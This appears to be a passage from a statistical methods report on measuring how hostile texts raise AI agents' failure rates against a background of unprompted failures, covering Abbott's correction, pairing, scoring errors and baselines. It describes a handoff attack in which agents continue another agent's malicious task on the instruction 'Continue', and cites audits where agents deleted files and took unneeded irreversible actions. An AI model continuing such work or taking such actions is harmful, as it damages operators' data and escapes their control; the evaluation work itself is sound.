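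Suppose the text has no effect and the two runs in each pair are independent, each with a 35% chance of failing. In about 23 of 100 pairs only the treated run would fail, and in another 23 only the control run would. The wrong formula would give about 23/65, or 35%, for a text that does nothing. Subtracting the pairs in which only the control run fails gives zero, the correct answer. The 60% would be right only if each control run did exactly what its partner would have done untreated, in which case the text would have prevented the 7 failures.

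Pairing leaves the estimate alone but changes its standard error. The covariance between the two outcomes in a pair is the share of pairs in which both fail, minus the share expected if they were unrelated: 0.28 − 0.67 × 0.35 = 0.0455. With *n* pairs the variance becomes

[*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − θ̂)² *c*(1 − *c*) − 2(1 − θ̂) Cov(*T*, *C*)] / [*n*(1 − *c*)²].

Pairing lowers the standard error from 8.1 to 7.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of 35% to 64%. Without pairing, an evaluator would need about 120 runs per arm to get the same precision. Fieller's method, which can also account for the covariance, gives 34% to 63%. The gain is modest because the correlation between paired outcomes is only 0.2. If the covariance were negative, pairing would widen the interval, and the evaluator would have to report the wider interval.

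McNemar's test checks whether the text has any effect, using only the 46 pairs in which exactly one run fails. If the text has no effect, either run in a pair is equally likely to be the one that fails. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 39 to 7, in either direction, would then be about two in a million. The same result applies to the net difference and the corrected rate, since both are zero when the two failure rates are equal.

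McNemar's test doesn't measure the size of the effect. A split of 39 to 7 gives the same result from 100 pairs as from 10,000, although the net difference is 32 percentage points with 100 pairs and 0.32 with 10,000. The exact version of the test, however, remains valid when the counts are tiny. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's comparisons, two methods disagreed on only three runs, and all three favoured the same method. A paired bootstrap gave a one-sided *p*-value of 0.044, which looks significant, while the exact McNemar test gave 0.125. An evaluator needs at least six disagreements, all favouring the same method, before the two-sided *p*-value can fall below 0.05.

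### Repeated runs of the same task

All the calculations above assume that the pairs are independent. They usually aren't if the 100 pairs come from 20 tasks with five pairs each. A hostile text that works on a task once will probably work on it again, so the fifth pair adds less information than the first.

There is a simple way to allow for this. Give each pair a score:

- 0 if both runs fail
- 1 − θ̂, here 0.51, if only the treated run fails
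- −1 if only the control run fails
- −θ̂, here −0.49, if neither fails

The scores add up to zero. The standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by the number of safe control runs. This gives 4.83/65, the same 7.4 points as before. To allow for clustering, the evaluator first adds up the scores within each task, then squares the task totals instead of the individual scores. Scores that tend to agree within a task then produce larger totals and a larger standard error. This is the usual correction for clustered scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for average accuracy, and here it is applied to the corrected rate. The evaluator can pair a task's treated runs with its control runs in any order, because the task's total comes out the same.

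If the scores of two pairs from the same task have a correlation of 0.25, the standard error rises from 7.4 to 10.5 points. If all five pairs of a task always give the same result, the 100 pairs provide only as much information as 20 independent pairs, and the standard error is 16.6 points. McNemar's test also understates the uncertainty in these cases because it assumes the pairs are independent.

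For a bootstrap interval, the evaluator should resample tasks rather than runs, including all of a task's treated and control runs each time it is drawn. The Python library *evalci* (2026) works this way, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions, because several paraphrases of one question aren't independent. That paper also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% smaller than the correct ones.

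With few tasks, even these methods give intervals that are too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered evaluations, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

Whether to resample tasks depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a benchmark from performance on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the larger population is wider because the score also depends on which questions were selected. An evaluator who cares only about these 20 tasks can keep them fixed and resample the runs within each one. Most evaluators want to say something about tasks the agent hasn't met yet, which requires resampling tasks.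 The sampled tasks should also resemble the ones the agent will meet, and computing an interval can't ensure that they do.

The same distinction helps in deciding whether to add more tasks or run each task more times. Extra runs reduce the chance variation within each task, but not the variation between tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variation when comparing pairs of models on the same questions, and found that the chance variation was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models needed to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

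Wang expects even larger gains when the two systems are very similar, which is encouraging for an evaluator who compares an agent with itself. But extra runs would help much less if a hostile text works on almost every run of some tasks and almost no run of others. A pilot with a few runs per task would show whether this is the case.

### How many control runs to buy

If the arms are unpaired and every run costs the same, the evaluator should split the runs so that one more treated run would reduce the variance as much as one more control run. Applied to the variance formula, this gives

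*n*_c/*n*ₜ = (1 − θ̂) √(*c*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]).

Replacing 1 − θ̂ with (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*) simplifies the right-hand side to the square root of an odds ratio:

*n*_c/*n*ₜ = √([*c*/(1 − *c*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)]).

In the example, the best ratio of control to treated runs is √(0.54/2.03), or 0.51, which is about one control run for every two treated runs. With 200 runs in total, the best split is 132 treated and 68 control runs, which gives a standard error of 7.7 points, compared with 8.1 for an equal split and 9.4 for the reverse split. Rosenheim and Hoy concluded that the best number of treated replications in insect tests is generally equal to the number of controls or slightly higher. The best split here also favors treated runs, but by a wider margin.

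Staying close to an equal split loses little precision and has several advantages. An equal split allows pairing, and the 100 pairs above, which also used 200 runs, had a standard error of 7.4 points, which is lower than that of the best unpaired split. The net difference, which many evaluators will report alongside the corrected rate, is most precise when the arms are almost equal. A control arm that serves several treatments also needs more runs. With *k* treatments of similar strength, the best ratio of control runs to treated runs per treatment is √*k* times the ratio for a single treatment, so with four hostile texts the control arm should be about as big as each treated arm.

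The formula is least trustworthy when the background rate is low. The second agent from the earlier comparison fails 5% of its control runs and 52% of its treated runs. The best split of 200 runs would leave only 36 for the control arm, with a 16% chance of seeing no control failures. If that happened, the variance formula would treat the background rate as exactly zero.

### When no control run fails

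When 20 control runs produce no failures, the exact two-sided 95% interval for the background rate runs from 0% to 17%. At a rate of 17%, there would still be about a 2.5% chance of 20 safe runs in a row, since 0.83^20 is roughly 0.025. In general, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*) for *n* safe runs. An evaluator who wants to show that the background rate is below 1% needs about 370 control runs without a failure.

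A recent test of how unsafe behaviour passes between agents has control arms of this size. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, of Tencent's Zhuque Lab, wanted to know whether an agent that rarely starts something harmful will continue it when another agent has already begun. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios, such as releasing software or handling medical messages. They ran each scenario once under each of three conditions:

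- In the normal condition, the agent received a legitimate task.
- In the direct condition, it received a malicious request.
- In the handoff condition, it received a history in which another agent had accepted the same malicious request, looked up the relevant facts and was about to take the harmful action. The only new instruction was "Continue".

A Qwen model with weakened refusals produced the other agent's work. A protected log recorded whether the tested agent carried out the harmful action, so harmful words alone didn't count. The normal condition replaces the malicious request as well as removing the history, so it isn't quite a control run as this report defines it. Correcting for it gives the combined effect of the malicious request and the history.

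Harm occurred in 0 to 5% of normal runs and 40 to 95% of handoff runs across the four models that Wu and colleagues tested in the benchmark's main format. The last column below shows how far the corrected rate would fall if the true background rate were at the top of its exact 95% interval, which is 17% for a model with no failures in normal runs and 25% for a model with one.

| Model | Normal task | Handoff | Corrected rate | Corrected rate with the highest plausible background |
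|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 94% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 84% | 80% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 46% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 28% |

The background hardly matters for the models that nearly always continued the harmful work. It matters most for glm-5.3-flash-ioa, where it could account for 12 of the 40 points. Even there, the handoff arm is the larger source of uncertainty, because 8 failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 64%. An interval for the corrected rate should include the uncertainty from both arms. The Bayesian method does this without special treatment of the zero. Combining the worst ends of both intervals would be too pessimistic, since both arms are unlikely to be that far off at once.

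The handoff almost certainly has some effect. None of the normal runs caused harm, so in each of the 8 pairs where glm-5.3-flash-ioa failed after the handoff, only the treated run failed. McNemar's test on a split of 8 to 0 gives a *p*-value of 0.008, and the other three models have stronger results. Wu and colleagues do not treat the low normal rates as estimates of how often agents go wrong unprompted. They calculate that 0 of 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 13.9%, using a one-sided limit, and note that the scenarios differ too much to take even that figure literally.

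Their own main comparison uses the direct request as the control for the handoff, which separates the effect of the inherited work from that of the malicious goal. For deepseek-v4-flash, 8 of 20 direct requests and 17 of 20 handoffs led to harm, and every scenario that led to harm under the direct request also did so under the handoff. The handoff led to harm in 9 of the other 12 scenarios, so the corrected rate is 75%, with a standard error of 12.5 points.

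For Qwen3.8-27B, 18 of the 20 direct requests led to harm. The handoff caused harm in both remaining scenarios, but one scenario that had failed under the direct request was safe after the handoff. The corrected rate is (2 − 1)/2, or 50%, and the variance formula gives a standard error of 61 percentage points. Fieller's method doesn't exclude any value.

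## What to do when untreated runs fail often

Many entomology laboratories discard a test when more than 20% of the control insects die. An entomologist applying that limit would not have calculated a corrected rate for Qwen3.8-27B, because its control runs failed too often. The limit would also exclude the running example, which has a background rate of 35%.

### The 20% rule

WHO's *Standard operating procedure for testing insecticide susceptibility of adult mosquitoes* (2022) describes a test in which mosquitoes spend an hour in a bottle coated with insecticide. The laboratory counts the dead a day later, or three days later for one slow insecticide. What it does next depends on how many died in the uncoated control bottles:

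- Below 5%, it leaves the result uncorrected.
- From 5% to 20%, it applies Abbott's formula.
- Above 20%, it discards the test and repeats it.

The procedure dates from the same year as WHO's *Manual for monitoring insecticide resistance in mosquito vectors and selecting appropriate interventions*, which replaced WHO's 2016 test procedures. Researchers also follow the rule outside resistance monitoring. *Larvicidal effect of Endod (Phytolacca dodecandra) seed products against Anopheles arabiensis* (Zeleke, Shimo and Gebre, 2017) used it for a plant poison in water, and *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation* (Kumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used it for poisoned fruit juice.

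The exact limits are conventions. The CDC, the US public health agency, ignores control deaths only up to 3%, but it allows Abbott's formula above 20% when the mosquitoes are "essentially irreplaceable". In test guidelines from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, the limits vary by animal. They are 10% for honeybees and bumblebees, 15% for mason bees and 30% for the midge *Chironomus*, according to the OECD's *Validation Report for the Test Guideline describing the Mason Bees* (2025). An older version of the OECD's fish test allows 10%.

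High control mortality suggests that the animals were sick or that the laboratory handled them badly. In the trials behind the mason bee guideline, more control bees died when laboratories housed them alone, and knocking bees out with carbon dioxide killed some of them. Control mortality was especially high in laboratories taking part for the first time, and it fell as they gained experience. In most of the tests with high control mortality, all or nearly all of the poisoned bees died too, so those tests could hardly measure the poison's effect.

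The limit for mason bees is higher because laboratories have less control over the quality of the bees, and the OECD judged that a 10% limit would not be feasible. Such a cut-off therefore reflects what a competent laboratory can achieve with healthy animals of one species, not the point where Abbott's formula stops working.

Experts have been reluctant to set a limit on deaths in untreated bee colonies during field tests. *Acceptable levels of control and toxic reference mortality* (Vergnet, 2012) summarises the views of a working group, which concluded that sharp cut-offs were "neither desirable nor feasible" because natural mortality varies so much. The group still wanted clear guidance for regulators, and it would let researchers exclude a diseased colony if they could justify it.

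### Why the rule does not carry over

If the agent itself causes the failures in untreated runs, repeating the test will give about the same background rate, because the agent hasn't changed, whereas an entomologist who repeats a test gets a new batch of insects, which may be healthier. Throwing away the agent's results would also discard a finding about how it behaves in ordinary use.

Agents do cause such failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a safety audit of long agent runs that found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Most were destructive operations on files, data or databases. Many came late in a run, when the agent deleted files or freed resources to keep going as its context filled up. No laboratory technique would prevent these failures,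 and an operator would want to know about them.

Rerunning the control arm until it passes also biases the result. Suppose the true background failure rate is 25% and the evaluator accepts any control arm of 20 runs with no more than four failures. The first attempt passes 41% of the time, and at least one of three attempts passes 80% of the time. Control arms that pass have an average observed failure rate of only 16%, so the evaluator subtracts too little and attributes some of the drift to the treatment.

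The lower cut-off is no more useful. If 98% of mosquitoes exposed to an insecticide die, correcting for a 4% death rate among unexposed mosquitoes barely changes the result. But if an agent fails 10% of treated runs and 4% of control runs, the corrected rate is about 6%, and leaving out the correction overstates the effect by more than half. The calculation takes seconds, so an evaluator should always do it.

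The estimate becomes less precise as the background failure rate rises. The table applies the earlier variance formula to a treatment that would make half of all runs fail by itself, assuming independent action and separate arms of equal size.

| Background rate | Treated rate | Standard error with 100 runs per arm | Runs per arm for a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 5 points | about 120 |
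| 35% | 67.5% | 8 points | about 260 |
| 65% | 82.5% | 13 points | about 660 |
| 85% | 92.5% | 21 points | 1,800 |

With a background failure rate of 85%, only about 15 of the 100 control runs don't fail, and the whole estimate depends on how much smaller that number is in the treated arm. But precision declines gradually as the background rate rises. At a rate of 20%, where WHO would discard the test, the standard error is still only 6.6 points.

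### Finding the cause

A high background rate can come from drift, harness faults or scoring errors. The evaluator needs to know which, because only drift reflects how the agent behaves.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of whether failures are real or come from the test setup. Its system builds new test environments from existing benchmark tasks, runs agents in them and explains the failures. Of the 940 failures classified, 95.0% were substantive, 3.1% came from the harness and 1.9% were about formatting. In nine environments every agent tested had failed, but the reference solution passed in all nine, so a failure rate of 100% can be real.

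These were failures to complete tasks, not safety failures, and the environments had already been through strict checks. Of 1,451 attempts to build an environment, Huang and colleagues rejected 349 because the reference solution failed or because doing nothing passed. A separate AI reviewer then rejected 638 of the rest. A benchmark without such checks could have a much larger share of spurious failures.

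In a manual check of 20 accepted environments, one had a wrong expected answer and five others had an unclear output format. With a sample this small, the true share with either fault could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. This is compatible with the 95%, since an agent can fail for a real reason even when the output format is also unclear.

An evaluator can adapt the first check to safety by confirming that the scorer marks a scripted run that breaks the rule as a failure and one that completes the task properly as safe. The run that does nothing is less useful here, because it usually breaks no rules. Someone should also compare the scorer with the task instructions, because neither scripted run would reveal a shortcut that earns credit without the intended work. Such shortcuts were the reviewer's most common finding, appearing in 565 of the attempts.

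**Harness faults** can be common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, found that about 27% of the original trials ended in infrastructure errors such as crashes and provider interruptions, and removed them before counting failures. It kept the runs in which the agent ran out of time and scored whatever the agent had left behind, which passed in 11.8% of cases. Keeping these runs seems right, since slowness can be a property of the agent, but it can also depend on the harness. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of runs in one harness and 12 to 13% in three others.

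A harness might not report its own faults. In *Mingbird* (2026), a comparison of harnesses for small models, one harness lost its connection to the model in 8 runs and recorded all of them as completed. Such runs look like agent failures in a task score but like good behaviour in a safety score, because a disconnected agent can't break a rule.

How an evaluator counts broken runs can greatly change the corrected rate. Suppose 27% of the runs in each arm of the running example broke down before the agent could act. If the evaluator counts them as safe, the treated rate falls from 67% to 49%, the background rate from 35% to 26%, and the corrected rate from 49% to 31%. Excluding them leaves the corrected rate at 49%, as long as the breakdowns are unrelated to the treatment or the task.

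*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, has a sensible policy for errors and unscored runs. It retried temporary connection errors a limited number of times, but never automatically repeated an action with consequences. It didn't count unscored runs as refusals or as safe runs, and it reported how many runs were scored (2,062 of 2,073 in one set of experiments).

### Scoring errors

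A scorer can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a safe run scored as a failure, and a miss is a failure scored as safe. The scorer's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches. Here is the running example with different scorers:

| Scorer | Measured treated rate | Measured background rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 67.0% | 35.0% | 49% |
| False alarms on 5% of safe runs, no misses | 68.7% | 38.3% | 49% |
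| Misses 20% of failures, no false alarms | 53.6% | 28.0% | 36% |
| Misses 20% of failures, false alarms on 5% of safe runs | 55.3% | 31.3% | 35% |
| False alarms on 5% of safe control runs and 15% of safe treated runs, no misses | 72.0% | 38.3% | 55% |

If the scorer catches every real failure, false alarms at the same rate in both arms don't bias the corrected failure rate. A 5% false alarm rate removes 5% of the survivors from each arm, so the ratio of survivors in Abbott's formula stays the same. The false alarms act like another source of background failures and only raise the standard error slightly, from 8.1 to 8.5 points.

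When the scorer misses failures, it adds false survivors to both arms, but more to the treated arm, which has more failures to miss. The errors therefore don't cancel, and the treatment looks weaker than it is. The last row shows a problem specific to hostile texts. If the scorer reacts to the text itself, it will raise more false alarms in the treated arm and make the treatment look stronger.

Benchmarks that check only the end result may miss many failures. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) adds a second grader that also reads the agent's messages and its log of calls to other programs. This grader flags failures in some runs that pass the ordinary evaluator. In one example, a model met the same fault twice, and once it retried the operation without checking whether the first attempt had gone through. The study also comes closer to Abbott's formula than the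 agent studies that only subtract. It compares each test environment with a matched version that lacks the hazard, and reports the share of passes in the hazard-free version that a model loses when the hazard is present. This is the same calculation under another name.

To correct for known scoring errors, epidemiologists use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. Write *m* for the measured failure rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the share of safe runs that raise a false alarm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the relationship

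*m* = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

Solving it gives

true rate = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

When the scorer misses nothing, *s* is 1 and this formula is the same as Schneider-Orelli's, with the false alarm rate as the background rate. For the scorer that makes both kinds of error, the treated rate is (0.5525 − 0.05)/0.75 = 67% and the background rate is (0.3125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 35%. Schneider-Orelli's formula then gives the correct 49%.

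The two steps combine into one. If *p*′ and *c*′ are the measured rates, substituting the Rogan-Gladen formula into Schneider-Orelli's gives

corrected rate = (*p*′ − *c*′)/(*s* − *c*′).

In the example this is 0.24/(0.80 − 0.3125), again 49%. The formula no longer contains the false-alarm rate, so an evaluator who is confident that this rate is the same in both arms needs to estimate only the scorer's sensitivity. To do this, people have to find real failures without using the scorer, and the evaluator then counts how many of them the scorer catches.

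Estimating a sensitivity of 80% from 50 real failures gives a standard error of about 6 points. If the evaluator had estimated 74% or 86%, the corrected rate would be 56% or 44%. The correction is also unstable when the scorer is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the uncertainty can grow sharply when *s* − *f* is small, and that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes the judge makes the same errors on each. Similarly, the correction here assumes the scorer is equally accurate in both arms, so the labelled failures should come from both.

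Rescoring the same runs will reveal errors caused by chance in the scorer, but not mistakes it makes every time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) re-evaluated 46 runs and found no disagreements.

### Repair, redesign or report

Once the cause is clear, the evaluator has several options, which are worth considering in the order below because the earlier ones require fewer resources or change the original question less.

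1. **Repair the test.** If the harness or scorer is at fault, fixing it lowers the background without changing the question. The evaluator should rescore both arms after fixing a scorer, and rerun both after fixing a harness. A repair needs an identified fault, though. Adjusting the test until the background looks acceptable amounts to repeating it until it passes.

2. **Shorten the horizon.** An agent usually has less opportunity to drift in a shorter run. In the mason bee trials, none of the 22 water controls exceeded the 15% limit after 48 hours, but four did after 96. The standard test therefore lasts 48 hours unless bees are still dying. The disadvantage is that the result describes only short runs, and a treatment that takes effect late may appear harmless.

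3. **Use a narrower definition of failure.** In the earlier example where drift causes wrong deletions and the hostile text causes uploads, counting only uploads could reduce the background rate to nearly zero. Under independent action, 49 of 100 treated runs uploaded a customer file, which gives 49% directly with a standard error of 5 points instead of 8. It also makes the independence assumption unnecessary for that kind of failure. But the count would miss any other harm the text did, such as distracting the agent into deleting more files. The evaluator should choose the definition before seeing the results and report the broader count beside it.

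4. **Add runs.** This is the natural choice when the drift is real and the evaluator wants to know about all failures over the full horizon. It is expensive, as the table of standard errors shows, and it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether drift and the treatment act independently.

5. **Report bounds only.** If the background is real and more runs are unaffordable, the evaluator can give the two failure rates and the range for the treatment-alone rate, which is as wide as the background rate. This avoids a precise-looking figure that depends on an untested assumption.

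Extra runs on tasks that the agent always fails are wasted, because tasks with no survivors in either arm don't affect Abbott's ratio. Of the 150 tasks in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the agent succeeded in all 8 runs on 77 and failed all 8 on 28. If 20 of the 100 tasks in the running example always fail, removing them leaves 47 failures in 80 treated runs and 15 in 80 control runs, and the corrected rate is still 32/65. Using the 40 saved runs on tasks similar to the remaining 80 would reduce the standard error from 8.1 to about 6.5 percentage points.

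The evaluator should use separate pilot runs to identify the hopeless tasks, since a task can fail every control run by chance. They should also report how many tasks they removed, because the raw failure rates no longer describe the full set.

When untreated runs fail often, the bounds on the treatment-alone rate can be too wide to be informative. With a background rate of 85% and a treated rate of 92.5%, the treatment-alone rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The background rate is known much more precisely, with a standard error of under 4 points from 100 runs. If the evaluator has ruled out harness and scoring faults, the report should lead with the finding that the agent fails about 85% of its runs without any treatment.

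## What to do when the background rate varies

The running example uses a single background rate of 35%, but an agent rarely fails equally often on every task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), 16 models attempted 99 coding problems five times each, and the fitted success rates for individual problems were mostly near 0% or 100%. These rates measure whether the code worked, but safety failures may be just as uneven.

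When background rates vary between tasks, the corrected rate is easy to misread because the tasks don't count equally towards it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out a similar problem with programs that predict failed runs, which can score well just by learning which tasks usually fail, even if they can't tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

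### How pooling weights the tasks

Suppose half the runs are of easy tasks and half are of hard ones, and a hostile text has a much larger effect on the hard tasks:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background rate | 5% | 65% | 35% |
| Treated rate | 24% | 93% | 58.5% |
| Net difference | 19 points | 28 points | 23.5 points |
| Corrected rate | 20% | 80% | 36% |

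The corrected rate is 20% for easy runs and 80% for hard runs. The pooled corrected rate is 36%, below their plain average of 50%, because pooling gives easy runs more weight. With 100 control runs of each kind, 95 easy runs and 35 hard runs end safely. The text can only make a visible difference to runs that would have been safe, and 73% of those are easy, so the pooled rate is 0.73 × 20% + 0.27 × 80%, or 36%.

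To get the general formula, write *c*ᵢ for the background rate of task *i* and θᵢ for its corrected rate. The net difference for the task is (1 − *c*ᵢ)θᵢ. If every task has the same number of runs in each arm, adding up the net differences and dividing by the total surviving share gives

pooled corrected rate = Σ(1 − *c*ᵢ)θᵢ / Σ(1 − *c*ᵢ).

Each task's weight is 1 − *c*ᵢ, so the tasks that fail most often without treatment count least. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (2016) proves the equivalent result for patients, which is that the overall ratio of treated to untreated survival is an average of the subgroup ratios, weighted by how many people in each subgroup would have stayed well without treatment. The corrected rate is 1 minus that ratio, so it uses the same weights.

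The net difference doesn't have this complication. The pooled 23.5 points is the plain average of 19 and 28.

The odds ratio, which many statistical programs report by default, behaves worse than either. It is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. Suppose a text raises the failure rate from 10% to 50% on one task and from 50% to 90% on another. The odds ratio is 9 on both tasks. When the tasks are pooled, the failure rate rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds ratio is only 5.4. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) lists this as a known defect of the odds ratio and proves that the survival ratio doesn't have it. Here the corrected rates are 44% and 80%, and the pooled rate of 57% lies between them.

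### Which average to report

The pooled 36% is the share of otherwise safe runs that the text makes unsafe in this mixture of tasks. An operator who plans to run the agent on the same mixture, with the same drift, needs either this figure or the net difference.

The plain average of 50% is the effect on a typical task. If drift and the text act independently within each task, it is also the failure rate the text would cause if a developer removed all the drift. It is suitable for comparing two texts, or two agents with different background rates.

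Using the pooled figure for such a comparison can make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose a new version of the agent drifts on only 5% of the hard tasks instead of 65%, and the text affects each kind of task exactly as before. The two kinds now have equal weight in the pooled corrected rate, which rises from 36% to 50%. Someone comparing the two versions by this rate would wrongly conclude that the new one is more susceptible to the text.

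The pooled figure also depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks. It would be 25% if 80% of the tasks were easy and 56% if 80% were hard. To predict the effect in a different setting, an evaluator therefore needs the corrected rate for each kind of task, along with the background rates and task mix in the new setting. The evaluator can measure those background rates with control runs alone, without attacking the agent again.

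All of this assumes that both arms contain the same tasks in the same proportions. If three-quarters of the treated runs but only half of the control runs used hard tasks, the treated rate would be 50% and the pooled corrected rate 23% even if the text had no effect.

### Correcting one task at a time

One way to get the plain average is to calculate a corrected rate for each task and average the results. This works only when each task has many runs.

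The formula is undefined when every control run of a task fails, because it divides by zero. If a task's background rate is 65%, three control runs will all fail 27% of the time, and five will all fail 12% of the time. Dropping these tasks mostly removes those with the most drift, so the result describes a different set of tasks. It can also bias the result upward. If a task's control runs all failed by chance and some of its treated runs were safe, dropping the task discards evidence against an effect.

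Setting negative corrected rates to zero causes a larger error. Suppose a text has no effect, every task has a background rate of 35%, and the evaluator runs each task ten times per arm. Chance will make about half of the nonzero corrected rates negative. An evaluator who sets the negative rates to zero before averaging will find an effect of about 11 percentage points.

Adding tasks doesn't reduce this error. With 1,000 tasks, the estimate would be very precise but would still show a false effect of 11 points. Adding runs per task reduces the error, but slowly. With 100 runs per arm on each task, the false effect is still about 4 points.

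Keeping the negative values still leaves a bias, with an average corrected rate of about −7 points in the same example. A task with unusually few safe control runs has a small denominator, so its corrected rate can fall far below −100%, while no rate can exceed 100%. This bias shrinks faster as runs are added, to about half a point with 100 runs per arm.

Pooling the counts before dividing avoids nearly all of this, because the chance errors of different tasks cancel in the totals. A reasonable compromise is to sort the tasks into a few groups before seeing the results, pool the counts within each group, and then average the groups' corrected rates. If each group has 20 tasks and each task has ten runs per arm, every denominator is based on 200 control runs.

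A hierarchical model can do this without fixed groups. It estimates a typical rate, the spread of rates between tasks, and each task's rate together. The fewer runs a task has, the more its estimate depends on the typical rate rather than the task's own observed rate. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it to combine repeated answers to many test questions.

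In the two-arm trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices attempted five laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. The researchers fitted statistical models that treated the tasks separately and others that partially pooled them. They chose a partially pooled model by cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts data left out of the fit, and used its predictions to calculate the ratio of the two arms' success rates. An evaluator can similarly use a fitted model to predict the failure rate in each arm, then put both rates into the formula to get a corrected rate.

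Partial pooling can give poor estimates when the model assumes the wrong shape for the spread of background rates. Many hierarchical models assume a bell-shaped spread, with most tasks near the middle. If the rates cluster at the two ends, as they did for the coding problems, a task with no failures in three control runs probably has a rate near zero, and moving its estimate towards 35% makes the estimate less accurate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* uses a beta distribution, which can put most of the tasks near 0% and 100%.

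### Assumed and borrowed baselines

Background rates can also change over time while the task stays the same. An evaluator who reuses last month's control runs, or takes a rate from someone else's paper, assumes that the rate hasn't changed.

Such a baseline can be badly wrong. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (October 2026), Singh used language models to control two simulated robots that pack objects together. A run counted as a failure if a plan brought the robots closer than a set distance. In one setting, 18 of 40 development runs failed without any intervention, so Singh registered 45% as the reference rate before the main experiments. In a later control arm, 9 of 39 runs failed (23%). In another campaign, where a software fault had left the planned interventions switched off, 6 of 36 runs failed (17%).

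Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 18 of 40 and 6 of 36 about once in a hundred times. Failures fell similarly in a second setting, from 9 of 40 development runs to 1 of 32 in the next set of runs without interference. Two later campaigns run entirely without interventions had 3 failures in 40 and 6 in 39. The recorded model, settings and system prompt were the same throughout. Singh doesn't know what caused the change.

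To see what this would do to a correction, suppose that 67% of treated runs had failed in the first setting:

| Source of the background rate | Failures | Background rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development runs | 18 of 40 | 45% | 40% |
| Later control arm | 9 of 39 | 23% | 57% |
| Later runs with the interventions off | 6 of 36 | 17% | 60% |

With a weaker treatment, the choice of background rate could reverse the conclusion. If 30% of treated runs had failed, the corrected rate would be −27% with the registered background and 16% with the background of 6 in 36. An evaluator who used the registered background would report that a harmful treatment protects the agent.

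A confidence interval doesn't protect against this mistake, since it only allows for chance variation around the old rate. With 100 treated runs, a treated rate of 67% and the 40 development runs as controls, the interval is 16% to 64%, which includes 60% only because it is so wide. More development runs would narrow the interval around the wrong answer. With 1,000 of them and the same 45% failure rate, it would be 23% to 57%, which excludes 60%.

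Deliberately choosing a high baseline isn't safe, because it can hide part of the treatment's effect. For a third setting, a set of simulated banking tasks, Singh saw no failures in 20 runs and registered a reference rate of 16.8%, the top of the 95% interval. That makes sense in a certification test, but if it were used in a correction and half of the treated runs failed, the corrected rate would be 40% instead of 50%.

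The banking tasks also show why fresh control runs are worth having even when the old rate seems reliable. In the first campaign, all 37 control runs counted as failures because they used a placeholder whose security check always reported a violation. The control runs made this fault obvious. With a borrowed baseline of 16.8% and no new controls, a similar fault in the scorer could have been mistaken for a very strong treatment effect.

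**Changes of model version.** *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) uses a separate baseline failure rate for each language model because the baselines differed. Different versions of one model also need separate baselines. Suppose an update cuts an agent's background rate from 35% to 20% but leaves its susceptibility to a hostile text at 49%. The treated rate falls from 67% to 59%. Correcting the new treated rate with the old controls gives 37%, so the update appears to have made the agent more resistant to the text. Correcting it with new controls gives 49%.

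Entomologists have long known not to rely on earlier tests. Finney warns that a poison's absolute strength "often varies very considerably from day to day", although its strength relative to a standard is usually fairly stable. In one example from Finney's book, the poisons were on average 60% more potent on the last test date than on the first. Fruit fly eggs exposed to X-rays gave the same response on several occasions over seven years, but Finney treats such stability as an exception that an experimenter has to demonstrate.

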